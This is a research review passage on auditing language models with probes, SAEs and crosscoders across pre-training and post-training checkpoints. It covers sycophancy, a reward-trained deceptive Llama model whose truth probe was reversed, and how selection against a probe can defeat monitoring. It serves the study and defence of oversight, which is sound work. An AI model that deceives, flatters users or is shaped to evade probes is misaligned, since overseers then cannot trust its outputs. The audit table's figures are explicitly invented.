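Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, followed features through the training of two models from Pythia, an older open family, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. Each model has 154 published snapshots, from step 0 to step 143,000, and they chose 32, including all 20 from before step 10,000. They trained a single crosscoder on a middle layer of all 32 snapshots, so each latent had a separate decoder vector for every snapshot. A longer vector should mean the feature is stronger at that point. To check this, they fitted probes for each feature in a smaller crosscoder. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the vector lengths, so features with longer vectors were easier to read.

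Some features existed in the random starting weights and then faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the model was mainly learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur. More complex features tended to form later, though the correlation was only moderate (0.31).

Most features also changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They rotated slowly after that, and their final directions still resembled those just after the turn. A probe fitted before step 1,000 would therefore be useless later, but one fitted soon afterwards might keep some of its accuracy.

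Few features seem to have vanished. Ge and colleagues found that most of those that emerged were present in more than 60 per cent of the snapshots. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, which could be present in at most 21 of the 32 snapshots (66 per cent) because the other 11 come from before that step. However, a crosscoder is more likely to detect features that several models share, so it may have missed short-lived ones. The training task also stays the same throughout pre-training but changes in post-training, so features that survive the first may not survive the second.

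A long decoder vector doesn't show that the model uses a feature. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured use as well, in Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about 1 billion parameters. They tested subject–verb agreement and estimated each feature's indirect effect (IE), which is how much the model's preference for the correct verb changes when the feature is set to zero. They then computed each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

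$$\text{share}_c = \frac{|\text{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'} |\text{IE}_{c'}|}$$

One Pythia feature that responds to "man" had shares of 0.52 after 1 billion tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. Anyone who compared only the first and last checkpoints would think its role had hardly changed. Another feature, for compound nouns in scientific writing, mattered only at the middle checkpoint. In the OLMo model, accuracy had mostly levelled off by 33 billion tokens, but the activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. A tool built for an earlier checkpoint may therefore not work on a later one, even if the model's behaviour is stable.

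Researchers could also take both measurements during post-training. If a feature's indirect effect fell to zero while its decoder vector stayed the same length, that would be good evidence of suppression.

### Trait directions from pre-training into post-training

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tracks steering directions for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) through 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and into post-training. Base models don't reliably follow instructions to adopt a trait, so the researchers described a character called Alex who had the trait and asked what Alex would do. They computed each steering direction as the difference in average activation between answers showing the trait and answers showing its opposite.

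The first usable directions appeared 0.22 per cent of the way through pre-training, after roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, but the method only works once a model can write coherently. The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with those at the end of pre-training. They could still steer the fully post-trained model, but directions from later checkpoints generally worked better.

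The team also applied the base model's directions after each stage of post-training. Supervised fine-tuning weakened only the impolite direction's effect. DPO weakened the effects of the evil and sycophantic directions, and reinforcement learning made little further difference. By contrast, nearly all the change in the direction of Olmo 3's evaluation-awareness probes came during supervised fine-tuning. Post-training may therefore change how a model encodes a concept at one stage and how much the concept influences its output at another.

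The evil direction had a stronger effect after supervised fine-tuning. Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits are easier to extract from instruction-tuned models, but that can't explain the increase, because the tests used the base model's directions throughout. The switch to a chat format could have caused it.

The paper concludes that post-training never erases these directions, but steering alone can't establish that, as the toy model showed. The results mostly held in a second model, Apertus 8B, but evil directions taken from checkpoints before 13 trillion tokens had almost no effect on its post-trained version.

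Truth probes give clearer evidence that post-training can make some information harder to read. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) compared base and chat versions of three Llama models. Probes trained on other kinds of truth and falsehood detected sycophantic lying (telling users what they want to hear) at close to chance in the chat models and much better in the base models, though still with an AUC below 0.75. The chat models do represent sycophantic lying, and a probe trained on examples of it can detect it. But post-training had separated its representation from those of other lies, so a general truth probe would miss it.

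### What open releases provide

Olmo 3 is one of the best families for this work because Ettinger and colleagues released the intermediate checkpoints along with the data, training code and logs. Base training has three stages: pre-training, a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens, and an extension to longer texts. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used 42 checkpoints from these stages. Outsiders can also download separate versions from after supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) used these versions of the 7-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models, downloaded in autumn 2026 with no permission needed.

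The release also includes models trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model, with no supervised fine-tuning in between. These could help separate the effects of the two methods, which were partly confounded in the comparison by Shi and colleagues. However, the 32-billion-parameter model's checkpoints don't form a single sequence, because the Olmo team midtrained it in two parallel runs and then merged them.

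Older checkpoint series are still useful. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) studied OLMo 2, Pythia, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal alongside Olmo 3. But the developers of most open-weight models publish far less. Qwen 3 32B, for example, has no published base model.

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2 in December 2025. Unlike Olmo 3's release, it includes ready-made SAEs for both pre-trained and instruction-tuned models. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. At selected layers, the SAEs have up to about a million latents. The team started each instruction-tuned model's SAE from the matching pre-trained model's SAE and trained it further on real users' prompts and Gemma's answers. The two SAEs are therefore the same size, and a latent in one has an obvious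 counterpart in the other.

The two dictionaries were trained on different text, however, so a change in a latent could come from Gemma's post-training or from the switch from web text to chat. A latent for something that never comes up in the chats gets little training signal, so it may keep its old direction whether or not the instruction-tuned model still uses it. Researchers can partly avoid these problems by applying the pre-trained dictionary to both models on identical text. For some settings, the release also includes copies trained from different random seeds. Its crosscoders join layers within a single model rather than joining the two versions.

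### What outsiders can get for closed models

Ordinary customers of a leading closed model can't see its activations or obtain its base version or intermediate checkpoints. They can read the interpretability results in system cards but can't rerun the tests on other prompts or on an earlier version.

Selected assessors have recently begun to get more access, for example under OpenAI's November agreements with Goodfire and Apollo Research. How much Apollo can learn will depend on who selects the checkpoints it sees. To tell what post-training changed, Apollo would need at least one checkpoint from before post-training began and others from between its stages.

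### What each kind of access settles

With the base weights, auditors can tell whether a model lost a concept or never had it. They can also check whether their tool can detect the concept at all.

Intermediate checkpoints can help an auditor find which training stage caused a difference between models, since the difference may not show in their behaviour until a later stage. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared six copies of a model that differed only in the last part of pre-training. After the same supervised fine-tuning, they scored within a few points of one another on refusal, general ability and instruction following, but they refused harmful requests at different rates once they had all been through the same DPO. An auditor who had only the checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning onwards might blame DPO for a difference that began in pre-training.

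Post-training data can show whether developers trained against a concept deliberately or changed it by accident. Even a small part of the data can cause an accidental change. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news writing to otherwise identical fine-tuning data. The model became better at judging newspaper and textbook passages, but it tended to label human chat messages as AI and AI ones as human. Probe results on the texts themselves barely changed. Nobody could have traced the reversal to the added examples using only the weights.

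Auditors can more easily separate a change in the model from a difference between dictionaries if they train the dictionaries on the same text, with the same number of latents and the same sparsity. They also need to train a dictionary with a second random seed as a baseline. Gemma Scope 2 meets only some of these conditions.

Developers should also fit probes before reinforcement learning starts, while examples of the state are still easy to collect. They would need to keep the labelled prompts, the activations and the chosen threshold. A probe fitted only afterwards can't show what reinforcement learning changed.

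The last requirement is an interpretability measure that nobody has used in training or to choose between models. Otherwise Goodhart's law applies, and a clean result could mean only that developers kept the version that passed. An outside assessor could hold the measure and apply it after the developer has chosen a final model. The measure would also have to differ enough from the developer's own tools, because a model selected to pass one probe would probably pass another trained on the same labelled examples.

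### A worked audit

Suppose auditors are studying sycophantic agreement, in which someone endorses a claim they know is false in order to please another person. The auditors have 500 texts that contain it and 500 similar texts that don't. A latent in the base model's dictionary distinguishes the two sets, but no latent in the post-trained model's dictionary does. The auditors have all the access described above, and they run these tests in order.

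| Test | Result | What it indicates |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Run the same texts through the base model | The base latent stays silent too | The texts are unsuitable, and the silence says nothing about post-training |
| 2. Apply the base dictionary to the post-trained model and read the latent's score before the cut-off | The score still separates the texts | Feature drift, with a gap in the newer dictionary |
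| 3. Apply a probe fitted to the base model's raw activations | It works although both dictionaries fail | A gap in the dictionaries |
| 4. Fit a new probe to the post-trained model's raw activations | It works where the old probe failed, and beats a text-only classifier | Re-encoding |
| 5. Remove the direction that worked and measure the effect on the output | The effect is much smaller than in the base model | Suppression |
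| 6. If both probes fail, try other layers, positions, prompts and kinds of probe, then brief retraining | Nothing recovers the concept | Erasure is the best remaining explanation |

Test 5 is worth running even when an earlier test has given an answer, because a model can both re-encode and suppress a concept. In test 6, the retraining examples must not reveal what the auditors are trying to recover. Deeb and Roger, for example, used unrelated dates.

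In test 3, the old probe could also score well below chance. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a truth probe whose AUC was 0.000 on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that reward training had made deceptive. On a version that researchers had only instructed, it was at least 0.985. An AUC of 0.000 means the ranking was perfectly reversed, so the information was still there. In other models, instructions that made the model deceive every time also reversed the probe, so reward training may not have been the cause. The probe may have been tracking the answer the model was about to give, which matches the truth only when the model is honest.

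For test 4, auditors can also map the post-trained model's activations into the base model's activation space and rerun the old probe, as Duan did. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used similar maps to transfer probes, steering vectors and whole SAEs between models of different sizes. Because such maps work even between separate models, a successful mapping shows that the information is available, but not that the original feature persisted throughout post-training.

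The figures below are invented to show how the results might look. The last column shows how much the log-odds of a flattering reply against an honest one change when the auditors remove the direction the new probe found.

| Version | Old probe (AUC) | New probe (AUC) | Effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.93 | 0.93 | −1.5 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.60 | 0.92 | −1.3 |
| After DPO | 0.57 | 0.91 | −0.2 |
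| After reinforcement learning | 0.56 | 0.91 | −0.1 |

If a text-only classifier scored 0.70, the new probe would clearly be detecting more than the wording. Supervised fine-tuning re-encoded the concept but left most of its influence intact, and DPO then suppressed that influence. Removing the direction cuts the odds of flattery by a factor of about 4.5 in the base model, compared with 1.1 in the final model. Someone with only the base and final models would see both changes at once and couldn't tell which stage caused which.

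The auditors compare two fixed replies because the final model rarely flatters anyone. If they counted flattering answers instead, removal would seem to do nothing, because the model gives so few of them even without it.

The effect in the final model may also be small because the probe found a direction that correlates with the concept but isn't the one the model uses. The auditors could test this by copying the whole activation from a text with sycophantic agreement into a matched text without it. If even that hardly changed the reply, suppression would be much more likely.

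Auditors could locate the change with model stitching, which joins the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of another. Laubrock did this with base and post-trained models and found that the weights responsible were in the early layers for authorship judgements and in the middle layers for judgements of negated statements, so auditors shouldn't assume that suppression happens just before the output.

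### Limits of full access

Even complete access to a recent base model doesn't provide an untouched starting point, because people have posted chatbot conversations online and written at length about AI. Newer models can therefore learn from the output of older post-trained ones during pre-training. Developers also add such material deliberately, as the Olmo team did in midtraining. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) builds an assistant persona into pre-training itself, with a special token to mark the assistant.

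If a concept is already weak in such a base model, an earlier model's post-training could be the cause. Olmo 3's last checkpoint before midtraining is a cleaner baseline than the finished base model, and researchers can search its published data for chat transcripts. The Pythia models were trained on text that predates ChatGPT, but they are too weak for many of the questions auditors would ask.

Many of those questions also make little sense for a base model, which has no user to deceive, although it can continue a story in which one character deceives another. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had to ask what Alex would do, so their directions describe a character in a text. For questions about the assistant's own conduct, the checkpoint after supervised fine-tuning may be the earliest sensible comparison, though some of the changes have already happened by then.

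Keeping and reading checkpoints also takes a lot of storage and compute. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 gigabytes. Saving a copy every 1,000 steps of a 1.4-million-step run would take about 20 terabytes, and on the same schedule a trillion-parameter model would need nearly 3 petabytes. The tools for reading checkpoints can also be large. The crosscoder that Ge and colleagues trained on Pythia-6.9B had an encoder and a decoder for each of 32 snapshots, with about 8.6 billion weights in total, more than Pythia-6.9B itself. Both the storage and the size of the crosscoder grow in proportion to the number of snapshots, so developers of large models would probably keep only a few per stage and add more around the points where behaviour or activations change quickly.

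Spending on security is harder to cut, because every copy that a developer keeps for auditors needs the same protection as the finished model. A late base checkpoint has most of the finished model's knowledge and few of its refusals, so a thief might prefer the checkpoint. Assessors could avoid creating further copies by running their tests on the developer's machines, but they would then need to confirm that the checkpoints came from the training run that produced the released model.
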